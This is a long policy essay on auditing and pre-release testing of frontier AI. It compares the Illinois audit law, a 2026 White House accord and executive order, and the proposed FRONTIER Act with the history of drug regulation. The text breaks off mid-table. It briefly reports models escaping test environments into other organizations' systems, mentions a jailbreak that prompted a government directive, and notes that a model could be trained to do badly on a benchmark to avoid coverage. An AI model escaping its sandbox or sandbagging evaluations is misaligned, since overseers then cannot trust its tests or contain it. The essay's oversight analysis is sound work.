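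From January 1, 2028, these large frontier developers must each hire an independent auditor every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the law. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read these unredacted documents on its premises and forbid copies or notes.

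The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe each material deviation and the reason for it, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The report must describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed, name the people who did the work, and disclose any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

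The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. It must also send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and to the attorney general, and keep the full version for as long as the model is in use plus five years. Only the attorney general can sue over violations. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue. For the largest developers it is trivial, so the published report may worry them more than the fine.

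### What the auditor can conclude

The law requires each large developer to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it, so a large part of the auditor's job will be to check whether the developer does follow it. The auditor could establish quite a lot this way, but some important questions would remain open.

| Promise in the framework | What an auditor could establish | What would remain open |
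|---|---|---|
| Test each model for help with biological weapons before release | Whether staff ran the tests in time, on the version they released | Whether the tests would have revealed a dangerous ability |
| Add safeguards if a model scores above a set level | The score, and whether engineers added the safeguards | Whether the level is low enough, and whether a skilled attacker could get around the safeguards |
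| Restrict access to the model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Who had access, and when | Whether the restrictions would stop a foreign intelligence service |
| Have a senior committee approve each release | Whether the committee met, saw the test results and had the power to refuse | Whether it made a good decision |

The middle column is still valuable. A developer under pressure to launch might test an early version of a model and release a later one, or let an executive overrule the committee by email. Outsiders would be unlikely to learn of either without an audit.

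An auditor can answer every question in the middle column and still sign a clean report on a dangerous model, because each developer sets its own thresholds for measuring catastrophic risk and chooses its own safeguards. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

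### The reward for promising less

A compliance audit gives developers a reason to write weaker frameworks. Suppose Company A makes 40 specific promises, such as finishing a named test two weeks before each release, and Company B makes ten. Both are equally well run, and each promise has a 5% chance of being broken in a given year, independently of the others. Company A has a 13% chance of keeping all its promises that year (0.95⁴⁰), while Company B has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰). Company A does more for safety but is much more likely to have to publish a report listing its failures.

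Company B could do better still by making its promises vague. If it promises "testing appropriate to the model's capabilities," hardly anything it does will count as a deviation. Its lawyers would probably suggest this wording anyway, because precise promises create legal risk.

The New York law gives some reason to think AI developers may try to limit their exposure under the Illinois law. Employers in New York changed how they used the software, or did not publish their results, when an unfavorable audit could be used against them. AI developers have fewer ways to avoid the Illinois law, so they would most obviously limit their exposure through the framework.

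Several parts of the law do discourage vague or incomplete frameworks. A framework must cover listed topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and incident handling, so a developer cannot leave out the difficult ones. It must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's consensus on best practice. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a company replaced six weeks of testing with "appropriate testing," journalists, rivals and its own safety staff would notice, and the company would have to explain the change publicly.

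These provisions are better at stopping a developer from weakening a strong framework than at making it strengthen a weak one, because a company that starts with vague promises has nothing to justify. The reference to best practice could eventually provide a minimum standard, but only if the industry agrees on practices specific enough for an auditor to check.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia promised to work on such standards when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord followed incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta went beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organizations' systems.

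*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, including whether they hack into systems without permission. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. Third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

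In one respect, the accord requires more than the Illinois law's compliance audit, because the auditor must judge whether controls are working. The auditor also reports to a board committee, which does not run the product teams.

However, nobody outside the companies can enforce any of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Neither Mascellino nor *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions any qualifications for the external auditor, any test of independence, a deadline for the first audit or a duty to publish the results. A company could keep the promise with a short visit from a consultancy that has never tested a model, and the public might not be able to tell that from a serious outside investigation.

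The people involved disagreed about what the accord was for. Basu reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start," while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for AI safety. The accord's text leaves open the possibility of later laws or regulations, which matters in Illinois because a developer can satisfy the state law by following federal rules that the state agency considers substantially equivalent. The accord itself could hardly qualify because it creates no legal requirements, but a federal law based on it might.

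### How deep should an audit go?

Neither the Illinois law nor the accord specifies how much certainty an audit should provide. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much they can rely on an audit.

AAL-1, the lowest level, is the best of current practice, and its conclusions are mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. At AAL-2 the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less of what the company says on trust and examines risks across the whole company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4 an auditor would accept still fewer assumptions and cover all the relevant systems, processes and risks. Both levels would need new research first, including pilot audits at the leading developers.

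The higher levels require access to much more than policy documents. Depending on the audit, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors examine the inside of a model, how the company trained it and how the company divides up its computing power. Auditors could also read records of decisions and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's.

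Brundage and colleagues warn that AI systems change so often that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors periodically review slow-changing things, such as management and safety culture, in depth. A major release or serious incident would trigger another review, and software would monitor the parts that change fastest. Each finding would come with the conditions under which it holds, and would expire when those conditions were no longer met.

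The Illinois law comes close to AAL-2 in some ways. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must examine how the company is run as well as its models. The security restrictions are not a serious weakness, since Brundage and colleagues themselves suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality. But Latham & Watkins describe a right to "materials," which might not include interviewing engineers or running new tests on a model. The audit is also narrower than the one Brundage and colleagues want, in which auditors compare a company's practices with the best in the industry as well as with its own policies. And because audits are yearly, a model released in February 2028 might not appear in a published report until 2029, when many customers could already be using its successor.

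A developer could therefore comply with the Illinois law by commissioning a thorough audit, near AAL-2, but it could probably also comply with a cheap document review that falls short of AAL-1. Because the report must describe its methods, a careful reader might be able to tell which kind of audit was done if the developer does not redact too much. Other readers could tell too if auditors had to state an assurance level on the first page.

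### Is a weak audit law better than none?

Supporters of starting with a modest law can point out that such a law can pass. No member of the Illinois House voted against SB 315, and it is hard to imagine the same result for a law that let auditors block a release. Once the law is in force, developers have to organize their records and get used to letting outsiders in, while auditors learn which documents matter. Legislators can then tighten the rules using evidence that did not exist before.

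New York provides some support for this. Wright and colleagues credit Local Law 144 with creating business for algorithm auditors and making more information public. Researchers used the published audits to identify the law's flaws, and Gerchick and colleagues turned their findings into ten recommendations for future laws. These included a central public archive and a standard format, because the researchers had spent hundreds of hours looking for reports that employers posted in odd places and sometimes overwrote. The comptroller's staff used the same audits to show that the city was enforcing the law poorly.

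However, the lessons were mostly about how to write an audit law. Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell from the results whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it or had no effect. Legislators can tighten a weak rule, but governments can also loosen it, as the Pentagon did when it suspended outside cybersecurity assessments just before most contractors would have needed them.

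The objection to weak laws is that people will think an audit means more than it does. This happened almost immediately in New York. Gerchick and colleagues quote news reports from the summer of 2023 that said companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist." The law required companies to publish some ratios, but nobody had set a standard for them to meet. An applicant who believed the news reports had less reason to question a rejection than one who knew this. A clean Illinois audit could mislead people similarly, and the stakes would be higher if customers, insurers or legislators took it as proof that a model was safe.

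Illinois can prevent false comfort more easily than New York could, because its law covers only a few companies, each of which produces one report a year. The state could require every report to say on its first page that the auditor did not judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Making sure the state learns from the audits will be harder. The emergency management agency has to issue guidance and write annual reports, so it could compare frameworks and point out the vague ones. But it will routinely receive only redacted copies of the audits. If developers remove the details of failed tests and missed deadlines, the officials responsible for improving the law will know little more than anyone who visits the companies' websites.

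## Does testing before release build expertise?

The Illinois audits will often come after customers have started using a model. Under a licensing rule, a company cannot sell its product until it passes, so the company will pay well for people who can get the product approved quickly.

Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $5 million in profit a day, and there is a 50% chance that testers will send it back for another 30 days of work. The expected cost of delay is $75 million. A team of specialists who cut that chance to 20% would save the developer an expected $45 million, so they would be well worth hiring for $20 million. Under a yearly audit, the developer could keep selling the model. A bad report might embarrass the developer, but the Illinois fine would be at most $3 million.

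The specialists' work depends on what convinces the testers. A developer will hire scientists if it needs a sound experiment to get approval, and lobbyists if it needs connections with officials. US drug regulation shows what can happen when the law requires experiments.

### How drug approval created trial specialists

Under a 1938 law, a company had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up a sedative called thalidomide by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the 60-day period. The drug was later found to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale. Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug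 was effective as well as safe and to get FDA approval before selling it.

The amendments also required the proof to come from "adequate and well-controlled" studies by qualified experts. A controlled trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't. If 90 of 100 people recover within a week of taking a new cold remedy, and 90 of 100 recover just as quickly on a sugar pill, the remedy does nothing. Companies had often relied on testimonials from doctors, who might be impressed by the remedy because they saw only the patients who took it.

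Drug companies hired statisticians and physicians to decide how many patients a trial needed, how to divide them into groups and which result would count as success. They later bought much of this work from contract research organizations, which run trials for many companies. Dennis Gillings, a biostatistics professor in North Carolina, founded one called Quintiles in 1982. Its successor, IQVIA, employs more than 80,000 people. The 1962 law gave every company with a new drug the same reason to pay for good trials, but growing public spending on medical research and cheaper computers also helped the profession grow.

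The law also revealed how many ineffective drugs the market had missed. The FDA had to apply the new standard to drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962. By 1984, the agency had found 1,051 of the 3,443 products in that review ineffective, including some that doctors had prescribed for decades.

The economist Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), estimated that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law, and argued that patients lost more than they gained from it. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law, and that some of the missing drugs would have been useless.

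### Fees, reviewers and deadlines

The FDA needed experts too, and did not have enough. By the late 1980s, companies and AIDS patients were complaining about how long reviews took. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay a fee when they apply, and the agency spends the money on reviewers. The fee is now more than $4 million for an application with clinical data. In exchange, the FDA agreed to review most applications by a deadline, which was 6 months for urgent drugs and 12 months, later 10, for the rest. GAO found in 2002 that the median approval time for ordinary new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

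The deadlines may have made the reviews worse. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues tested this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) by comparing drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They found that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines, and then checked what happened to the drugs once patients were using them.

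| Later problem | Odds ratio for approvals just before a deadline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2% of other drugs were eventually withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. The confidence intervals are wide because withdrawals are rare, so the true effect could be much smaller.

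FDA staff replied in a letter to the journal that the data contained errors, and that the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction. Carpenter and colleagues revised their data and stood by their conclusion. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found the same pattern in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). Part of the result might arise because difficult drugs take longer to review and also cause more trouble later, but the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which should have been difficult too. The evidence is good enough to worry anyone who sets a deadline for testers, though it doesn't show that the 1992 law did more harm than good. The deadlines came with money for more reviewers, and patients got useful drugs sooner.

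### How far the comparison holds for AI

An AI developer would have at least as strong a reason as a drug company to avoid delay. If rivals overtake a model within six months, a 30-day wait uses up a sixth of its commercial life. A successful drug is usually free of generic competition for about a decade, and a month is a much smaller share of that time.

It is less clear what the developer's specialists would have to prove. In 1962 medical researchers already knew how to run a controlled trial, though many companies didn't run them. AI researchers have no equivalent method for testing the worst risks. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that they have no agreed way to measure loss of control, or AI that speeds up its own development. Even tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons are unsettled. Unlike a drug company, which hopes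 its trial will find an effect, an AI developer hopes the dangerous abilities it tests for are absent, and a weak test will fail to find them.

AI products also change more than drugs do. An approved pill keeps the same chemical, but within months of approval a developer may retrain its model or let it run programs on a user's computer. An approval would therefore need to state which changes require a new test. Developers might put off fixing faults if every small update required one, but if no update did, a developer could get approval for a cautious version and then make it less cautious.

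These are reasons to expect slower progress than in medicine, but the FDA also started without a finished standard. In 1970, eight years after Congress passed the law, it published detailed rules on what counted as a well-controlled study. Companies and universities could then argue about the rules and train people to meet them.

### The June 2026 executive order

The US government already tests some AI models before release, through CAISI. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test their models since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The testing gives CAISI's staff practice and may warn a developer of a problem, but the agreements are voluntary and set no pass mark.

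Some administration officials wanted more, and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts that they had publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI." In late May, President Trump called off the signing of a draft order after overnight lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, and said he did not want a "blocker" on America's lead over China. The order he signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was nearly identical to the draft, but it cut the government's early access to a model from up to 90 days to up to 30.

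The order told several agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models." A developer can volunteer a covered model for up to 30 days of government access before it goes to "other trusted partners," early users the government helps choose, so the wait before a public release could be longer than 30 days. Because the benchmark measures only cyber abilities, a model that was useful for making biological weapons but bad at hacking would not be covered under the order's text.

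The agencies had 60 days to design the rest of the process. They finished a framework around the end of July, and on August 4 the White House went over it with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. The White House has not published the framework. People briefed at the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit its own employees' use.

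### Ninety minutes' notice

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government stopped a release without using the new process. On June 12 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive about its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the directive as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. In response, Anthropic suspended both models for all users worldwide.

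According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the apparent trigger was Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The article calls the decision arbitrary because the government had not run a formal test or set a threshold for what was too dangerous. Customers had no warning. One, the founder of a litigation software company, described losing access in a declaration that the nonprofit Protect Democracy later submitted to a court.

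The government first let a few undisclosed organizations use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls completely on June 30. Forlini (2026) writes in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials worked with Anthropic in the meantime to strengthen the models' security. So the episode probably led to some safety work. But that work came after release, when a fix is most disruptive, and other developers could not learn from the episode what they should have tested.

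Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, instead of to everyone as planned. It released the model publicly on July 9, after the administration agreed. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default," as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports.

### Is this a licensing system?

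Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The president had just postponed the order to avoid blocking American companies, and the disclaimer fits that aim. There is also a legal reason for the disclaimer. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not create a licensing requirement without a law giving it that power, and the order does not cite one. The courts would quickly stop an attempt.

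Analysts on the left and right call the result licensing in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites officials' decisions about what standards models had to meet, who could use them early and when companies could release them to the public. A company that had just seen Anthropic lose its two best products would find it hard to refuse a "request." On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order set up involuntary preapproval from the start. In Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime."

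They are right about the pressure on the largest developers, at least in the summer of 2026. Emails that the government has acknowledged but not released also suggest this pressure. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), officials wrote to AI companies between June and September to identify the partners they had cleared for early access to a model. But "licensing" suggests a more orderly process than the one that exists. A drug company can read what the FDA requires, apply, get a decision with reasons and challenge it in court. An AI developer has no published standard to meet, and passing a review might not protect it from another export directive. The claim about pressure would look weaker if a leading developer declined a review, released its model anyway and suffered no consequences.

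A predictable license rewards the company with the best evidence. But when officials can respond to a reported jailbreak by giving a developer 90 minutes to comply with a directive, the developer has good reason both to test its safeguards against jailbreaks and to hire people those officials trust. The James Madison Institute warns that any power to hold back models will become a political tool for whoever inherits it. The risk is particularly clear with Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court.

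### What can a developer prepare for?

A developer can prepare for some of the review without seeing the criteria. The order makes cyber abilities the review's main subject, so the developer can hire people to measure how well its models hack and to make the safeguards harder to get around. It can also build the secure, closely logged environment that the framework reportedly requires. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to prepare for the classified benchmark and consider adding 30 days to their release schedules. Agencies may also share their assessments with developers, so a company that goes through several reviews will get a sense of what worries the government.

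But much of this knowledge stays with a few people. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* points out that most staff at AI companies lack security clearances, so the engineers who could fix a weakness may not be allowed to hear about it. Companies that were not invited to the August meetings know even less. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that developers of open models were unsure whether they could submit a model, and that some feared customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models.

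Independent testing firms may be in the worst position, since they have to build their product before anyone buys it. Suppose a startup thinks the government's standard could take three equally likely forms. A testing tool for one form costs $3 million to build and will bring in $6 million if the government adopts that form, and nothing otherwise. The expected income is $2 million, which is less than the cost, so the startup should not build the tool. If the government published the standard first, a tool built for it would make a $3 million profit.

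Griff Bohm, who invests in AI assurance companies, made a similar argument in a declaration for Protect Democracy's lawsuit to obtain the framework. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) quotes him as saying that investors can put a price on a known rule, even a burdensome one, but "what cannot be priced is an unknowable regulatory regime." Bohm would benefit from a published standard, and the brief cites no figures on investments that fell through. But his reasoning fits what happened in medicine, where trial specialists could study the FDA's published rules before they had a client.

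CAISI's reports could have helped fill the gap. But officials told it to stop publishing its model reviews while the agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Students and small firms lost a way to see how government testers work.

### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If a cyber benchmark includes real, unfixed software flaws, publishing it would reveal them to criminals. A developer that knew the exact tasks could also train its model to do badly on them and avoid being covered. Detailed results would show a hostile government which model to steal, and a list of trusted partners would show it where to look for a copy.

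The government has made a version of this argument in Protect Democracy's lawsuit. In a letter of October 30, it withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages and including the seven-page framework. Bot Mutiny quotes the government's statement that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security." The government also said it had drawn up the partner list from companies' confidential customer lists. By early November there was no sign that a court had ruled on these grounds.

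The argument for secrecy is much stronger for the test questions than for the rules of the review. A medical board can tell students which subjects an exam covers and what score they need without showing them the questions. Similarly, the White House could say which abilities it tests, how a developer can dispute a result and what happens after 30 days. The order classifies only the benchmarking process, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the White House is free to publish the framework or not. In September, ARI (2026), an advocacy group for AI safeguards, and a coalition ranging from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity accepted that parts of the framework might need to stay confidential, but asked for its standards, requirements and structure to be published. A threshold is harder to publish safely than a procedure because a developer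 might aim to finish just below it, though a test that a developer can beat by knowing the pass mark is probably a poor one.

### A deadline is only as strong as the staff

Even if the government published its rules and made the test compulsory, it would still have to decide what happens when the testers run out of time.

| Rule | Time allowed | If the reviewers do not finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 drug law | 60 days, which the FDA could extend to 180 | The company may sell the drug |
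| Drug law since 1962, with the 1992 fees | At first 6 or 12 months for most applications | The drug stays off the market |
| June 2026 AI order | Up to 30 days | The order does not say |
| OpenAI's June 2026 proposal | A period set by Congress | The developer may release the model without penalty |

OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, published in the same week as the executive order, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Khan observes that the test would therefore constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry it out, and least when the agency was busiest. The 1938 drug law had the same weakness, and thalidomide stayed off the American market largely because one reviewer kept finding reasons to restart the review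 period.

Testers can miss deadlines even when their annual capacity looks ample. If CAISI has two teams and each needs 30 days to test a model, it can test 24 models a year. But there are about five leading developers, and if all five submit a model in the same week because none wants to launch last, three models will reach the deadline untested. This risk also weakens a developer's reason to hire specialists. The team at the start of this section saved its employer $45 million by making a failed test less likely. If there is a 60% chance that the model is released before testing is finished, the team saves only $18 million on average, and the developer will no longer pay $20 million for it.

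Keeping the model off the market until the testers finish would preserve the incentive, but an understaffed agency could delay good products for months, as the FDA did in the 1980s. As a compromise, Khan suggests giving testers who miss a deadline a limited extension, instead of automatically permitting release. That would help during a brief rush, but not with a permanent staff shortage.

More testers would help with both. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and expects scarce experts to be harder to pay for than computing power. A fee of $20 million a year from each of five developers would raise another $100 million. Each developer in the example above would lose $20 million in profit from four days of delay, so it might gladly pay the fee for a faster review. But the developers would probably ask for a firm deadline in return, as drug companies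 did, and the new testers would then be under the same pressure as the FDA's reviewers to finish on time.

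## What does licensing the auditors add?

A government that cannot hire enough testers can license private firms to do the testing and make developers pay them. Illinois does not license its auditors, who will mainly check compliance. A licensing agency could turn away weak auditors and revoke the licenses of careless ones. It could also ask auditors to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

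The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Congress has not passed, would make the largest developers hire licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). California enacted a voluntary scheme in September 2026. Both resemble an older academic proposal called a regulatory market.

### Regulators that compete for clients

The proposal comes from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license several private regulators, which could be companies or nonprofits. Each developer would have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators, which would work out how to achieve the outcomes and check its clients. The government would check the private regulators.

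Suppose the government decides that chatbots must refuse at least 99.9% of requests for help with making a dangerous virus. One private regulator charges $4 million a year and uses software to search conversations for failures. Another charges $6 million and employs biologists to try to trick the chatbot. If both regulators' clients meet the target, developers will choose the cheaper regulator, and the other will look for a cheaper method. An agency that wrote one rule for everyone would have to choose the method itself, and might still be enforcing it after attackers had found a way around it.

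Hadfield and Clark, in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), do not think such markets will work in all circumstances. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws heavily on their work but is more optimistic. It predicts that AI agents will let small teams do far more of the governing, and that competition between private bodies will reveal better ways to do it.

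Competition between private regulators could lower their standards. The $4 million regulator may be cheap because it misses problems, and a developer may like it for that reason. Careful regulators would then lose clients until they relaxed their standards or closed. Clark and Hadfield respond that private regulators should not compete on how well they achieve public goals. The government sets those goals and oversees the regulators to make sure they meet them.

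Licensing private regulators works only if officials can tell whether each one is meeting its goals, which is hard when the goal is to prevent rare disasters. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 2% chance. The lenient regulator has an 82% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the strict one has a 95% chance. Officials who waited for disasters would usually be unable to tell the two apart. They need earlier evidence, such as a second test that finds a weakness the private regulator missed.

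### Paying regulators to be vigilant

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies how a government should pay private regulators. In its model, a regulator can spend money on good detection methods or save the money and detect nothing. The government cannot tell which the regulator has done, but AI companies can, and they decide how careful to be after finding out. Companies and regulators learn by copying others who earn more.

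The government could pay a regulator a bounty each time it catches an unsafe company, or it could pay every regulator and take the money back from any that missed unsafe behavior. Bova and colleagues call the second option a "vigilant" incentive. The table uses their main settings, with good methods costing an extra $1 million. The government pays $1.2 million, and a good regulator has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. The figures are each regulator's gain or loss in millions of dollars.

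| How companies behave | Bounty: good regulator | Bounty: poor regulator | Vigilant: good regulator | Vigilant: poor regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −1.00 | 0 | +0.20 | +1.20 |
| Careful only if the regulator is good | −1.00 | 0 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Never careful | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The middle row shows why bounties fail. A good regulator deters its clients from misbehaving, so it finds nothing to report and loses $1 million. It then stops paying for good methods, and its clients become careless again. Under the vigilant incentive, the good regulator makes $200,000 and the poor one makes nothing.

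The vigilant incentive has weaknesses too. When companies are always careful, a poor regulator earns more than a good one, so regulators become complacent and companies can become careless again. When companies are never careful, even a good regulator keeps its payment only 36% of the time, so good methods would be unprofitable unless the government offered about $2.8 million. Bova and colleagues see a benefit in offering less, because very generous payments would also slow down companies whose products carry little risk.

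The model doesn't fully answer the race-to-the-bottom objection, because it matches each company with a regulator and so leaves no way for a company to shop around for a lenient one. It also assumes the government will learn what a regulator missed. Bova and colleagues stress that a regulatory market needs a government able to monitor AI companies itself.

### Three sizes of developer

Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

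| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with it |
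| Very large frontier developer | Over the past three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire an IVO to assess the adequacy of its safety measures and report at least every six months |

The audit rules apply only to developers that pass both the revenue and the spending threshold. A laboratory that sold nothing could therefore spend $12 billion and train the most capable model in the world without needing an audit. This gap is strange because the bill otherwise covers the risks of models that developers use only internally. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if a dangerous model became cheap to train, Congress would have to pass another law to bring its developer under the audit rules.

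The compliance audit is similar to the one in Illinois, but the auditor would have a clear right to interview staff and examine systems as well as documents. Penalties could also be much larger, up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a developer that skipped the audit for a year.

The IVO has a harder job because it must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," which the bill defines as enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the model passes. An IVO that put the chance at 3% would expect $60 billion in damage and fail the model. No existing test can reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance, so two honest IVOs could disagree, and the developer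 would prefer to hire the more optimistic one.

This standard can also let a developer skip cheap precautions. In the same example, a $100 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $10 billion in expected damage. But the model already passes without it, and under the bill the IVO would recommend only the fixes needed to reach the acceptable level. A better standard would also require any safeguard that clearly prevents more harm than it costs.

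### Getting a license and losing it

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would get developers to fix problems, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary could issue a license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise.

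The bill lets applicants propose their own methods, as Clark and Hadfield wanted. This suits a field in which nobody knows the best test. A firm with a better one could use it without waiting for the government to rewrite its rules. But the Under Secretary would need staff who could tell a good new method from a bad one, and such staff would be as hard to find as CAISI's testers.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of an IVO that misled the government in its plan, failed to follow the plan in an important way, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the license if models the IVO had verified turned out not to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. A retest that exposed a serious weakness could be enough, even if nobody had been hurt.

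As an exception, an IVO would keep its license if it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended adequate fixes, and that the failure happened because the developer did not make them. The result is similar to Bova and colleagues' vigilant incentive, because the IVO keeps earning fees while its clients behave well and loses its income if the government finds something the IVO should have caught.

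This gives an IVO a strong reason to report bad news. It might also pad its reports with many minor concerns so that it could later claim it had warned of a problem. That would offer limited protection, because the IVO must also sign an opinion on whether the developer's response is adequate. If it approved a weak response, it would struggle to blame the developer afterward.

However, revocation could also punish an IVO that did careful work and missed something no existing method would have found. The Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke a license in that case. The Under Secretary would also have reason to hesitate if there were only two IVOs in the country, because every very large developer would need one by law and the remaining IVO might not have room for the other's clients.

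### One assessment, day by day

Imagine a very large developer called Halden that hires an IVO called Tern. Halden has tested whether its newest model can help someone make a biological weapon, but the test left out the laboratory planning software that customers can connect to the model. Tern recommends repeating the test with the software and disabling the connection until Halden has the results. The FRONTIER Act would set the following deadlines.

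| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Tern sends its report to the Commerce Department and Halden at the same time |
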